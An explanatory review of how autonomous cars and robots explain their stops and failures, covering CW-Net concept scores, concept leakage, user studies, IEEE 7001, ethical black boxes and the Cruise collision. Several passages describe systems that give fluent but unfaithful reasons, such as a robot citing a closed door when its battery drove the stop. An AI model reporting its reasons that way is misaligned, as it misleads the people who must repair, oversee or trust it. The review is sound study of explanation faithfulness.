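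In one of them, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high probability for "Close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. To test this, the driver steered the car further away from them by hand and switched self-driving back on. The probability fell and the car drove off.

This is good evidence against the driver's first idea, though moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else. Moving the parked cars and leaving the test car in place would have been a cleaner test.

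However, the argument for causal faithfulness doesn't apply to this stop, because the researchers used a variant of CW-Net in which the classifier ran alongside the planner and its scores did not feed into the decision. The display gave the driver a good hypothesis, and the evidence for it came from moving the car.

### The stop beside a traffic cone

At another location, the car reliably braked next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the probability of "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone and repeated the test, the car stopped in the same place, with nearly the same patterns of speed and concept scores. On the researchers' measure of difference, the runs with and without the cone were 1.12 apart for one pattern and 1.6 for the other, compared with an average of more than 200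 for random events.

Removing the cone showed that the car would stop without it, but not that the stopped-vehicle score caused the stop. That conclusion is based on the network's design and the car's tendency across the tests to slow down when this score rose above 50%. Engineers could check it more directly using the recorded data, by lowering the score for every trajectory, rerunning the final layer and seeing whether the car would have driven on.

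A passenger could see that "I stopped because there is a stopped vehicle ahead" would have been false. A faithful answer would have been "My planner treated this as approaching a stopped vehicle." An interface could also check whether the scene description the planner received from the perception software included a stopped vehicle. If it didn't, the error started in the planner, and engineers would know not to start by checking the camera.

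CW-Net can't explain why the planner made this mistake. Kenny and colleagues note that the method can show that a scene resembles training scenes labelled "Approaching stopped vehicle", but not why the network treats them as similar. An earlier related method, PW-Net, compares the current situation with specific examples instead of general types. The researchers suggest combining the two. A display could then show the passenger the most similar training scene, and the passenger might see, for instance, that both roads narrow in the same way.

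### The stop in front of a cyclist

The researchers also tested whether the car would stop for a cyclist. In each run, the driver approached the cyclist and switched on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time in the first round of tests, which gave the driver good reason to think the planner was taking the cyclist into account. But the probability of "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds.

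A later analysis showed this caution was justified. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit the person. A rule-based backup system overruled the planner and stopped the car. Tomov notes that the planner was an earlier, experimental version with known gaps.

If someone had asked this car why it stopped, CW-Net alone could not have provided the right answer, because the planner hadn't commanded the stop. An interface that named the highest-scoring concept would have explained a trajectory the car didn't follow.

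The useful clue was a missing concept, and missing concepts are hard to interpret. A score below 1% could mean that the planner lacked information about the cyclist, or that it had the information but the classifier didn't detect it. The preprint's account of the test gives missing inputs as the cause, while its conclusion suggests that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists, or that the training method handled rare concepts badly. The remedies differ, since more training scenes wouldn't help a planner that never receives the cyclist's position.

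### Whether the explanations changed people's minds

For the preprint, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three stops in an online study with 120 people. One group received CW-Net's explanation of each stop, and a control group received a generic one, so that both had a similar amount to read. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first idea, for example that the cone had caused the braking.

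The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them, a very large difference of 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, then about 87% of the time a random person from the control group would agree with the mistaken idea more strongly than a random person who was given the explanations.

Participants in the study became less likely to blame the cone after learning that the car had detected a stopped vehicle. This shows that people take such explanations seriously, but not that they would notice a bad one. A false explanation that sounded equally plausible might have changed their ratings just as much.

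The Nature version reports studies in which people predicted what the car would do, which is a harder test. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes two of them. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and the other analysed data from 99 people to compare concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The concept explanations improved people's predictions, including during surprising events.

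The public-road recordings for the 99-person study came from a car driven by a person, so CW-Net's concepts can't have caused the movements in those clips. The concepts may have helped by drawing attention to what mattered in the scene, which is useful to a passenger but isn't evidence that people understood the planner's reasons. The Rundown also reports, from the researchers' project page, that they tested only a few scenarios and one type of planner, and that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages.

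### When the label doesn't fit the score

MIT News reports that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The preprint's figures were much weaker. On scenes the classifier hadn't seen in training, its average accuracy was 54%, its recall (the share of real cases it found) was 77%, and its precision (the share of its detections that were correct) was 23%. For example, if a concept applied to 164 of 1,000 scenes, a classifier with these averages would find it in about 126 of them and wrongly report it in about 423 others. The Rundown notes that the published version's supplementary results still show classification errors.

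An incorrect detection can still be the true cause of a stop, as it was beside the traffic cone. But when most of a concept's detections are incorrect, its name becomes doubtful too. If a score named "Approaching stopped vehicle" also rises for narrow lanes, shadows and parked lorries, it may have caused the car to stop, but "something that often goes with braking" would describe it better. The network's design guarantees that the scores affect the decision, but whether they match their names depends on the training.

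A score can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call concept leakage. Small differences between low scores are one way this can happen. In the preprint's formula, the final layer receives the classifier's raw scores, before they are converted into percentages. With the usual conversion, going from 1% to 3% changes the raw score about as much as going from 50% to 75%. A driver would probably ignore a cyclist score that moved from 1% to 3%, but the change could strongly affect the final layer's output. During training, the network could come to encode something else, such as the width of the road, in these small differences.

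Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, measured how much this matters in a flight simulator and a racing game. One of them, Julie Shah, also helped develop CW-Net. In the flight simulator, one aircraft follows another, and the network has four concepts: lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. At any moment, exactly one of the two pursuit concepts and one of the two vertical concepts apply.

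To find leakage, the researchers compared similar moments that differed in a single concept. For example, the aircraft might be in lead pursuit in both, but climbing in one and diving in the other. They replaced the climbing aircraft's concept scores step by step with the diving aircraft's and recorded how far each replacement moved the controls. Lag pursuit applied to neither aircraft, so replacing its score should have made no difference. If the controls moved, the lag-pursuit score carried other information.

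The table shows how much of the total effect came from concepts that really applied. CCW-Net is the researchers' own redesign.

| | CW-Net | CCW-Net | Even spread over all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | 50.0% | 94.5% | 50% |
| Racing game | 33.1% | 89.8% | 33% |

CW-Net did no better than an even spread, even though it identified the concepts correctly at least 90% of the time in both settings. When the aircraft was climbing in lead pursuit, the score for lag pursuit accounted for the largest share of the effect, 41%. If a pilot had asked why the aircraft moved, the answer "lead pursuit and climb" would have described the manoeuvre correctly but left out more than half of what drove the controls.

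The racing game suggests why leakage occurs. Its only concepts are left, right and straight, which don't specify how sharply to turn or how hard to brake. CW-Net still copied the expert's actions very closely, so its three scores must have carried much more information than their names convey. CCW-Net's average squared error was about 28 times as large, although both networks could complete the track. In the flight simulator, their errors were almost the same. Reducing leakage may therefore make a network somewhat less precise, at least when the list of concepts is very short.

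CCW-Net reduces leakage partly by making an absent concept contribute almost nothing to the final layer. Its training also penalizes the network in three cases: when changing an absent concept affects the output, when the concepts that apply can't reproduce the expert's action alone, and when the concepts' separate effects don't add up to the total. Most of the benefit came from the redesigned network, which still scored 88.1% in the flight simulator and 87.5% in the racing game without the extra penalties.

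Rountree and colleagues didn't test the planner from the road trials, so their percentages don't apply to the stop beside the traffic cone. But their results show that a network can decide entirely from named concepts and still give misleading reasons. They also found that mistakes in the training labels can do damage that developers would miss if they checked only how accurately the network names concepts. When 10% of the labels in the flight simulator were wrong, the share of the effect from concepts that applied fell from 97% to 72%, while that accuracy hardly changed.

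### Reasons that aren't on the list

An explanation from CW-Net can contain only the concepts that its developers chose. Suppose the hospital robot had a planner of this kind, with the concepts "Approaching closed door" and "Close to person" but none for the battery. The final layer could take the battery into account only through one of the existing scores. If the network learned to raise "Approaching closed door" whenever the charge was low, the robot might stop in front of an open door and report that it stopped because the door was closed.

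A longer list of concepts would help, but developers can't always predict which ones they will need. Rountree and colleagues removed one concept at a time from the flight simulator and retrained CCW-Net. The share of the effect that came from applicable concepts fell from 97% to between 80% and 95%, depending on which concept was missing. The loss is fairly mild, but the measure covers only the concepts still on the list, so it doesn't show whether a pilot would have needed the missing one to understand a manoeuvre.

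An interface could at least avoid naming a concept when no single concept explains the choice. It could compare the scores for stopping and driving on, as in the earlier example, and name a concept only if changing that concept's score alone would have reversed the decision. Otherwise it could reply, "No single reason I can name explains this stop."

### Reading and changing a VLA's internal activity

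Kenny and colleagues expect that their method could be extended to VLAs. Many VLAs have no list of candidate trajectories to score, so developers would have to decide where in the network to put the concepts. They would also have to retrain part of the network.

Researchers can instead leave the VLA unchanged and try to read its internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that does this without affecting the robot. The failure detectors in *SAFE* and from Podolinsky and colleagues are probes. A sparse autoencoder splits the activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment, and researchers then try to work out what each one represents. Rogers and colleagues took a similar approach to failed runs.

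None of these three studies explains why a particular robot stopped. Their evidence is similar to the display in the parked-car test, where the classifier ran alongside the planner. Such evidence can suggest what to test next but can't replace the test.

For a VLA, that test could be steering, which means changing a feature while the network runs. Suppose a feature is active whenever the hospital robot stands in front of a closed door. Engineers could replay a recorded stop, hold this feature at zero and see whether the network outputs a forward speed. They would also need to try random changes of the same size, because any large enough disturbance might produce a forward speed. If the network output one only when they suppressed this feature, they would have good evidence that the feature helped cause the stop.

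The engineers would still have to check what the feature represents. If every closed door in the hospital has a red sign on it, a feature that responds to red signs would pass the same test. The robot would then tell the nurse that it had stopped for a closed door, and it would stop again at the next red sign, even in an open corridor. To find out whether the feature responds to the door or the sign, the engineers could edit the recorded images, removing the sign in some and opening the door in others, and see which change switches the feature off.

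## What the answers do for the people who receive them

A nurse can hear a faithful explanation of why a robot stopped and still not know how to get it moving again. Researchers have therefore tested explanations on people, usually by making a robot fail and asking participants what went wrong or what they would do about it.

*Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* also reports why the 372 people who watched a video of a robot failing to hand over a cup thought it should explain itself. About 26% wrote that the failure didn't match their expectations. Another 22% wanted to confirm that the robot could do the task or would do it correctly, and 14% wanted to understand the robot better. Only 12% wanted to fix the robot or get someone else to. These viewers didn't need the cup, though, and a nurse waiting for a delivery would probably care more about repair.

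### Four outcomes

Studies of explanations measure four main outcomes, which at door D would look like this:

| Outcome | Test at door D | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | Does the nurse identify the locked door and the low battery? | Objective |
| Choosing the repair | Does she have the door unlocked or the robot charged? | Objective |
| Predicting behaviour | Does she know what the robot will do at the next locked door? | Objective |
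| Trusting or liking the robot | Does she agree that she would rely on it? | Subjective |

A measure is objective here if researchers can check people's responses against a known right answer. People's ratings of their own understanding are subjective, because they can feel sure of a wrong diagnosis.

Even objective scores depend on the scoring method. *Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (2021) scores most diagnoses with F1, a measure that penalizes both missed causes and wrong ones. For failures with several causes it uses recall, because missing a cause matters more there. A nurse who blamed only the lock would have found one of two causes, a recall of 50%. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the field has no standard measures, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

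Researchers rarely test prediction. The CW-Net studies of self-driving cars did, but the studies of robot failures below measured the other three outcomes.

### Naming the failed action or its cause

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) studied which information helps non-experts. A simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons, for example because the object was hidden or too far away.

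The shortest explanation gave only the failed action: "Robot could not find the object." A second version added the cause, that the object was hidden from view. A third gave the failed action and the last step the robot had completed, and a fourth included the failed action, its cause and the last completed step. A control group got no explanations.

The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who scored perfectly before hearing any explanation, which left 13 to 15 people per group. Each person first diagnosed six failures without help and suggested a repair for each, then did the same for twelve more with their group's type of explanation. The researchers compared how much each group improved.

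People who heard the cause improved significantly more at finding the fault than those who heard only the action (p = 0.014) or nothing (p = 0.001). The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. In choosing repairs, they improved more than people who heard nothing (p = 0.007), but the paper reports no significant advantage over hearing only the action. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020) does report that advantage, from an earlier experiment with 45 people. Naming the cause therefore probably helps people choose a repair, though the evidence is weaker than for finding the fault.

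The result for finding the fault is also less surprising, because someone who has just heard that the object is hidden hardly needs to diagnose anything. To choose a repair, they still have to work out that whatever is in front of the object needs to be moved.

Das and colleagues recommend also mentioning the last completed step. Explanations that included this step did better than no explanation, but the paper doesn't report that they did significantly better than explanations without it. The paper's evidence for including the cause is much stronger.

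The fullest explanations seemed to help most when the cause was inside the robot, such as a software or hardware fault. For these failures, people chose repairs significantly better with them than with no explanation. When people could see the cause, the improvement was not significant. At door D, the nurse can find out that the door is locked by trying the handle, but she can't see the robot's battery reserve.

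### When people have to carry out the repair

Choosing a repair on a screen is easier than doing it next to a robot. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) had 55 people work with Baxter, a two-armed robot, to fill a shelf. None had physically worked with a robot before. In each of four rounds, the person put four objects on a table and the robot tried to move them to the shelf. It failed with nine of the 16 objects, because it couldn't pick them up, carry them or reach the lower shelf.

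After each failure, the robot explained the failure at one of three levels of detail and asked for help. If it couldn't reach the lower shelf, the short version was "I can't place the object" followed by "Place it for me." In the medium version, the robot added that the destination was out of reach. In the full version, it also mentioned the last successful step and asked the person to put the object on the lower shelf.

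The level of explanation hardly mattered when the robot failed to pick something up, since people could see the problem and most solved it. It mattered a lot when the robot couldn't reach the lower shelf. In the first round, 20 of 33 people who heard the full explanation put the object in the right place, compared with 2 of 11 who heard the short one. The researchers think some of the others put it on the upper shelf.

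More detail didn't always help. When an object was supposedly too heavy to carry, 9 of 11 people succeeded with the short version, 6 of 11 with the medium one and 32 of 33 with the full one. People did significantly worse with the medium version than with the full one, and took significantly longer with it than with either of the others. Khanna and colleagues suggest that extra information can hinder people if it doesn't point to a solution.

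Differences in the requests may explain much of this. People who got the full version were asked to carry the object and "place it on the shelf", while the others were asked only to carry it. The full version therefore had both a better instruction and a fuller explanation, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The nurse, too, might benefit more from a clear request than from any amount of detail about the planner.

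Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the levels, even though the full version led to far more correct placements. With only 11 people in two of the groups, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, an engineer who collected only satisfaction ratings would have had little reason to choose the full version.

Hearing the same long explanation every time could become tiresome, so the researchers also tested shortening it. One group heard the full version in round one and the short version from then on. Another heard a shorter version each round, until in round four the robot only shook its head and moved its arm. The published table seems to have the headings for rounds three and four swapped, because its figures match the text only the other way round. On that reading, these were the numbers of people, out of 11 in each group, who put the object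 on the correct shelf:

| Explanations over the four rounds | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 2 | 2 |
| Always full | 8 | 8 |
| Full once, then short | 7 | 4 |
| Shorter each round, then no words | 5 | 2 |

Khanna and colleagues conclude that people who had already heard the full explanation did about as well with a shorter one as people who kept hearing the full one. This is plausible for round three, but in round four both groups with shortened explanations did worse than the group that always heard the full one. Groups of 11 are too small to show that two methods work equally well. A hospital could have the robot shorten its explanation only for staff who have already solved the same problem, and give the full one again if they hesitate.

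### Explaining before the failure

A robot can sometimes explain a problem before it causes a failure. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of a robot that had to put a screw in a tray called a caddy. Two versions spoke only after the robot had failed. One of these said only, "I could not complete my task." The other named the subgoal and the action that had failed, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw." The third version could speak earlier because it checked its assumptions as it worked, for example whether the caddy was within reach. If a check failed, the robot named the problem and the subgoal it would not be able to achieve.

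The researchers showed videos to 186 people online. Each person saw all three versions, each with a different failure, and chose a cause from a list. The table shows how many chose correctly.

| Failure | Only announced the failure | Named the failed action | Named the problem early |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screws in the bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

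The early version did best, and 127 of the 186 people preferred it. But only the early version gave the cause, so the results don't show whether explaining early helped. Testing that would require telling one group the cause before the failure and another group the same cause after it.

People's ratings of the timing don't settle this either, because people seem to judge a delay partly by what the robot says at the end of it. The robot spoke at the same point in both late versions, yet people rated the timing of the bare announcement as less appropriate, at 3.76 out of 7 compared with 4.35 for the other version. One participant complained that the robot had stood still for quite a while and then given no explanation.

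Speaking early has a practical advantage that a video study can't measure. If the hospital robot had checked the door record and its battery before it set out, it could have explained the problem to the person loading it. That person could have charged the robot immediately, and the nurse wouldn't have had to ask. But the robot could also speak too early, since some participants thought it reasonable for a robot to try to solve a problem itself before reporting it.

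### Templates and generated sentences

LeMasurier and colleagues' robot built its explanations from templates, which sometimes produced clumsy sentences. One participant asked for an explanation that "sounded gramatically correct". The researchers planned to compare the templates with explanations from a large language model. That comparison would need to measure how well people diagnose and fix the failure, as well as which explanation they prefer, because people may like a fluent sentence without understanding the failure any better. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues, who used a language model to reword facts about robot plans, acknowledge that a user study would be a fuller test than their measurements of the text.

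Das and colleagues compared scripted explanations with ones generated by a small neural network rather than a large language model. They trained the network on the robot's state and on explanations that people had written for each kind of failure. In an office it hadn't seen in training, it produced exactly the right sentence about 82% of the time, averaged over ten trained versions. Some of its errors gave the wrong cause, such as saying an object was too far away when it was hidden.

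The researchers then tested the best of the ten versions with 41 people in three groups. People who read its explanations found faults much better than people who got none (p = 0.0005), and about as well as people who read the scripted ones (p = 0.97). Only the scripted explanations helped people choose repairs significantly better than no explanation did (p = 0.038). For the generated ones, the p-value was just above the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.060), though the two types again did not differ significantly.

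The researchers conclude that generated explanations are just as effective as scripted ones, but with only 12 to 15 people per group, the study could have missed a difference that would matter in practice. The network had also learned to reproduce the scripted wording, so when it was right, both groups read the same kind of sentence. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would respond to the more varied and fluent answers of a modern language model.

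### Questioning an underwater vehicle

Most of these studies involved novices, but Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, tested explanations on 21 people who worked with software for autonomous underwater vehicles, including operators and engineers. Operators can't watch such a vehicle directly, and communication under water is limited and unreliable. The researchers' system, MIRIAM, adds a chat window to the mission display software, where an operator can type questions such as "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?"

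MIRIAM's reasons come from an expert, not from the vehicle's decision software. The expert watched recorded missions and explained aloud why the vehicle did what it did, and the researchers turned these explanations into a decision tree. When an operator asks a question, MIRIAM compares the tree with the mission so far, lists the possible reasons and labels its confidence in each as high, medium or low. Chiyah Garcia, Laskov and colleagues (2018), in *Explain Yourself*, point out that this method works with any kind of control software and predict that the answers will fit operators' own way of thinking. But the answers will give the vehicle's real reasons only where the expert understood the vehicle correctly.

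The study varied how many reasons the vehicle gave and how detailed they were. A brief reason might be that the vehicle was fixing its position by GPS. The detailed version added that this was at the start of a survey, to improve the data. Each participant watched three videos in which an operator questioned the vehicle, then rated statements from 1 to 7. Each group had seven people.

| | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
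|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand the vehicle | 5.31 | 5.00 | 5.86 |
| Worth reading | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Satisfaction | 5.56 | 5.51 | 6.06 |
| Trust (out of 100) | 76.7 | 68.4 | 72.0 |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons scored significantly higher for understanding than either alternative. No other differences were significant. The researchers describe the first row as a measure of people's mental models, their working ideas of how the vehicle decides and what it will do. But the participants, who were experts, only rated how much the explanations had helped. Nobody tested whether they could explain the vehicle's behaviour or predict its next move, so the study doesn't show which style made their mental models more accurate.

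Listing several possible reasons still helps when the system is unsure. In one video, the most likely reason changed as more information came in. A system that gave only one reason would first have given the operator the wrong one, while the longer list already included both. The hospital robot could likewise list possible causes after a protective stop whose trigger it doesn't know. At door D, the planner has already established that the lock and the battery are the reasons, so the robot should present them as facts about its plan, without adding guesses.

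### Trust after an empty or misleading answer

A placebic explanation, such as "I stopped because I couldn't continue," has the form of a reason but contains no useful information. If such explanations make people trust a robot more, higher trust is poor evidence that an explanation is good.

Admitting failure without explaining it doesn't seem to increase people's trust in a robot much. In *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, Thierauf, Law and colleagues (2024) showed people videos of a robot that couldn't pick up a caddy because its gripper was jammed. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.33 when the robot said nothing and 2.73 when it said only that it couldn't pick up the caddy, which was not a significant difference. When it added that its gripper was jammed, trust rose significantly to 3.82. Participants always saw the silent robot first, which could have affected its score, but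 the other videos came in random order.

Two other robots in the study detected in advance that they couldn't pick up the caddy. One waited for a new instruction, and the other scooped the caddy up without being asked. People rated their trust in these robots at 4.01 and 4.53, not significantly higher than their trust in the robot that failed and explained why. When they compared all five robots directly, however, they consistently put the robot that found its own solution in first place. A good explanation may therefore recover much of the trust lost after a failure, even if the task remains unfinished.

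LeMasurier and colleagues' results are more worrying. People trusted the robot more when it named the failed action but not the cause than when it only announced that it had failed (an average of 4.08 compared with 3.66). They were also more confident in their diagnosis (5.72 compared with 5.21), and both increases were significant. Yet when someone had moved the bin, people who heard the failed action were no better at finding the cause than those who heard only that the robot had failed.

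When the bin was empty, the explanation misled more people than it helped. The share who chose the right cause rose from 24% to 38%, but the share who thought the bin held screws that the robot couldn't detect rose from 5% to 52%. The robot's statement that it couldn't detect a screw was true, but these people inferred the wrong reason. In a real factory, they might have cleaned the camera instead of refilling the bin. The published averages for trust and confidence cover all three failures, so they don't show how confident the misled people were.

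In Das and colleagues' earlier experiment, any explanation made people more confident that they knew which action had failed, and made choosing a repair seem easier. But people who were told only which action had failed chose significantly worse repairs than those who were also told the cause.

Studies of robots that explain themselves with language models provide some indirect evidence. Most people surveyed about Sotomi and colleagues' robot found its explanations helpful, although the explanations contained nothing from the robot's planner. The participant who was less satisfied with Young and colleagues' guide robot had noticed that its words didn't match its movements. People may therefore object to a false explanation when they can check it against what the robot does, but they have much less to check it against when the robot has stopped.

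To test whether false explanations mislead people, researchers could stop a robot for the same reason in front of two groups, then give one group the true reason and the other an equally fluent false one. If both groups trusted the robot equally but the second group tried the wrong repair, trust ratings would be a bad way to choose an explanation system.

### From the laboratory to the ward

In all of these failure studies, the researchers planned or caused the robot's failures, so they knew the cause, which made objective marking possible. But that knowledge is also why most of the explanations were correct. Even in the live experiment in *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), the robot lifted the "too heavy" objects and then acted out a falling movement. A robot on a ward would have to find the cause itself, and its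 mistakes would reduce the benefits measured here.

Das and colleagues also gave each failure one cause and one repair, while the stop at door D has two causes and at least two repairs. Participants had little to do except watch or help the robot, whereas a nurse may hear the explanation while looking after a patient. She might remember less of a long answer than the participants did.

In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task* (Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld, 2024), 24 people watched in person as a robot failed, and the results were consistent with those of an earlier online study. This supports using videos to study how people perceive explanations, but people watching a video don't have to act on an explanation by, for example, finding a key or pushing the robot to its charger.

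The history of a robot's actions may also matter more when people can't see the robot. In an online study for *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie showed people a remote inspection robot that failed to complete its mission. In some conditions, including history in the explanation raised people's trust and confidence and helped them keep an accurate mental model of the robot. A hospital dispatcher several floors away might therefore need to hear where the robot has been, even if a nurse beside it does not.

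None of the participants in the main studies asked the robot their own question. The robots in the kitchen, shelf and screw experiments gave their explanations without being asked, and the underwater experts watched someone else type. So the results don't show whether a nurse would phrase her question in a way the robot understood, or ask again if the first answer didn't help. A hospital could find out by recording what staff ask after real stops, which repair they try first and how long the robot takes to start moving again.

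## What standards and law require a robot to explain

Neither the main technical standard on the subject nor European Union (EU) law gives a nurse a general right to be told why a robot stopped. The closest provisions are an optional level in a voluntary standard and a clause on ergonomics in EU machinery law. Most other duties concern records that investigators or authorities can read later.

### The IEEE's levels of transparency

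The IEEE is a professional body for engineers that also publishes technical standards. IEEE (2021) describes one of them, the voluntary standard IEEE 7001-2021, as setting "measurable, testable levels of transparency" for autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the draft that preceded it. The draft has separate levels for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers, because each group needs different information. These are the levels for users and investigators, in the paper's shortened version for robots:

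| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the scene around the robot and can play it back |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
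| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Answering the nurse's question requires level 3 for users, at which the robot explains its previous action in speech or on a screen. At level 4, she could also ask what it would do if someone unlocked the door.

A robot can comply with the draft without offering either function. It needs only level 1 for one of the five groups, so a delivery robot with a suitable manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider a bare claim of compliance misleading, and want assessments to give the level for each group. In one of their examples, the fictional manufacturer of a hospital cleaning robot rejects levels 3 and 4 for users because the robot has few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds. That may be reasonable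 for a vacuum cleaner, but the nurse couldn't learn from a warning light at door D that the robot was two units of charge short.

The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information that is "honest", relevant to the causes of the behaviour and meaningful to the person receiving it. Winfield and colleagues explain that false or deceptive information can't comply, so a made-up answer would fail, however convincing it was.

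However, each level requires only that the feature can be shown to be present. The user levels set no maximum error rate or method for checking answers. The single language model in Love and colleagues' experiment often made false statements, but an assessor who heard one fluent answer from it might well conclude that it had a working "why" function.

The levels for different groups are independent, so a manufacturer could provide the "why" function without logging the robot's reasons, which would make its answers hard to check afterwards. A hospital should therefore ask for both level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators. The standard's drafters also debated whether explanations were desirable at all, since an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors that a plain log would not.

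### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* says that driverless cars had simple recorders, from which investigators could learn what had gone wrong but not why. Better recorders could fill that gap.

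Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft standard. The box stores time-stamped records, which can include:

- battery level, sensor readings and camera images
- the movements the robot commanded and those it actually made
- what people told the robot and what it replied
- a code for each decision, with a reason in words.

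By default, the box might record movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and camera images every ten. When the box is full, it overwrites its oldest records. At door D, one record could contain the time, a battery level of 30, the decision to stop and the reason "no plan found".

The draft makes nearly all of this optional. It requires little more than times and a checksum, a number that helps reveal whether a record has changed. A box could therefore follow the draft and still contain no decisions or reasons. Any reason it does contain comes from the robot's own software, and recording a VLA's unfaithful reasoning trace would not make it more faithful.

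Accident investigators would be the main readers of the recorded data, though designers and operators could also use it to find faults. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) expects that a record of a robot's internal states would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. This is too optimistic when the cause lies outside the recorded states, as with a faulty lock sensor. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues more cautiously describe the data as one part of a wider investigation.

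The robot writes a record before anyone asks a question, so the wording of the question can't affect it. An answer, by contrast, selects from the available information and interprets it for one person. Winfield and colleagues want the box to support answers too, but they point out that this conflicts with the rule that data should flow only from the robot to the box, which keeps the box from affecting the robot's behaviour. A robot that read its own box to answer the nurse would break this rule. Engineers could instead give a copy of the records to a separate program that answers questions but can't control the robot.

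The box can also store the answer the robot gave the nurse, so an investigator could compare it with the reason the robot logged when it stopped.

### The Cruise collision

An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows why investigators need several kinds of record. A hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM). According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the taxi's sensors detected the first collision, and the taxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her. Luu, who published notes on the investigation, writes that the taxi stopped, then started moving again with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

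Cruise had the engineering consultancy Exponent investigate the technical causes of the accident and the law firm Quinn Emanuel review what the company had told regulators and the media. Koopman (2024) bases an analysis of the accident mainly on their reports and notes that the public version of Exponent's report is redacted.

Fox Business reports that Exponent reconstructed the accident second by second and found three errors. The taxi failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. As a result, it drove on instead of making an emergency stop.

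Cruise called the second movement a pullover manoeuvre. If someone had asked the taxi why it was moving again, "I've had a collision and I'm pulling over" would have been a faithful answer. But it would have left out the most important fact, that the taxi was dragging the woman, because the taxi had failed to locate her. A log of the taxi's decisions and reasons could have left this out too. The full video showed the dragging, so investigators needed a record of the scene as well as of the taxi's decisions.

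Cruise's first account to regulators was also incomplete. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason the DMV gave was that the company had not disclosed, at a meeting the morning after the accident, that the taxi had pulled forward and dragged the woman. Cruise said it had tried to send regulators the full 45-second video, but internet problems had cut it short (Electrek, 2024). Even the full video might not have been enough without someone pointing out what happened after the first stop.

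Smith (2024) notes that Cruise did mention both the pullover and the dragging in its 30-day report to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The omission the DMV alleged would still matter, because an account of the first impact that leaves out the dragging can deceive even if every sentence is true. It therefore helps that IEEE's draft rules out deceptive information as well as false information.

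The taxi's data couldn't show what Cruise's staff knew or whom they told. To find out, Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 internal documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). Smith points out, however, that the firm's clients included GM and that the firm's report omits GM's internal discussions.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

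*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold or put into use in the EU and applies from January 2027. Its broad definition of machinery would normally include a hospital delivery robot. The regulation excludes ordinary motor vehicles, so it would not cover a driverless taxi.

The duty to explain is one of several ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. "Where relevant", designers must adapt such a machine to communicate clearly to operators its planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and why".

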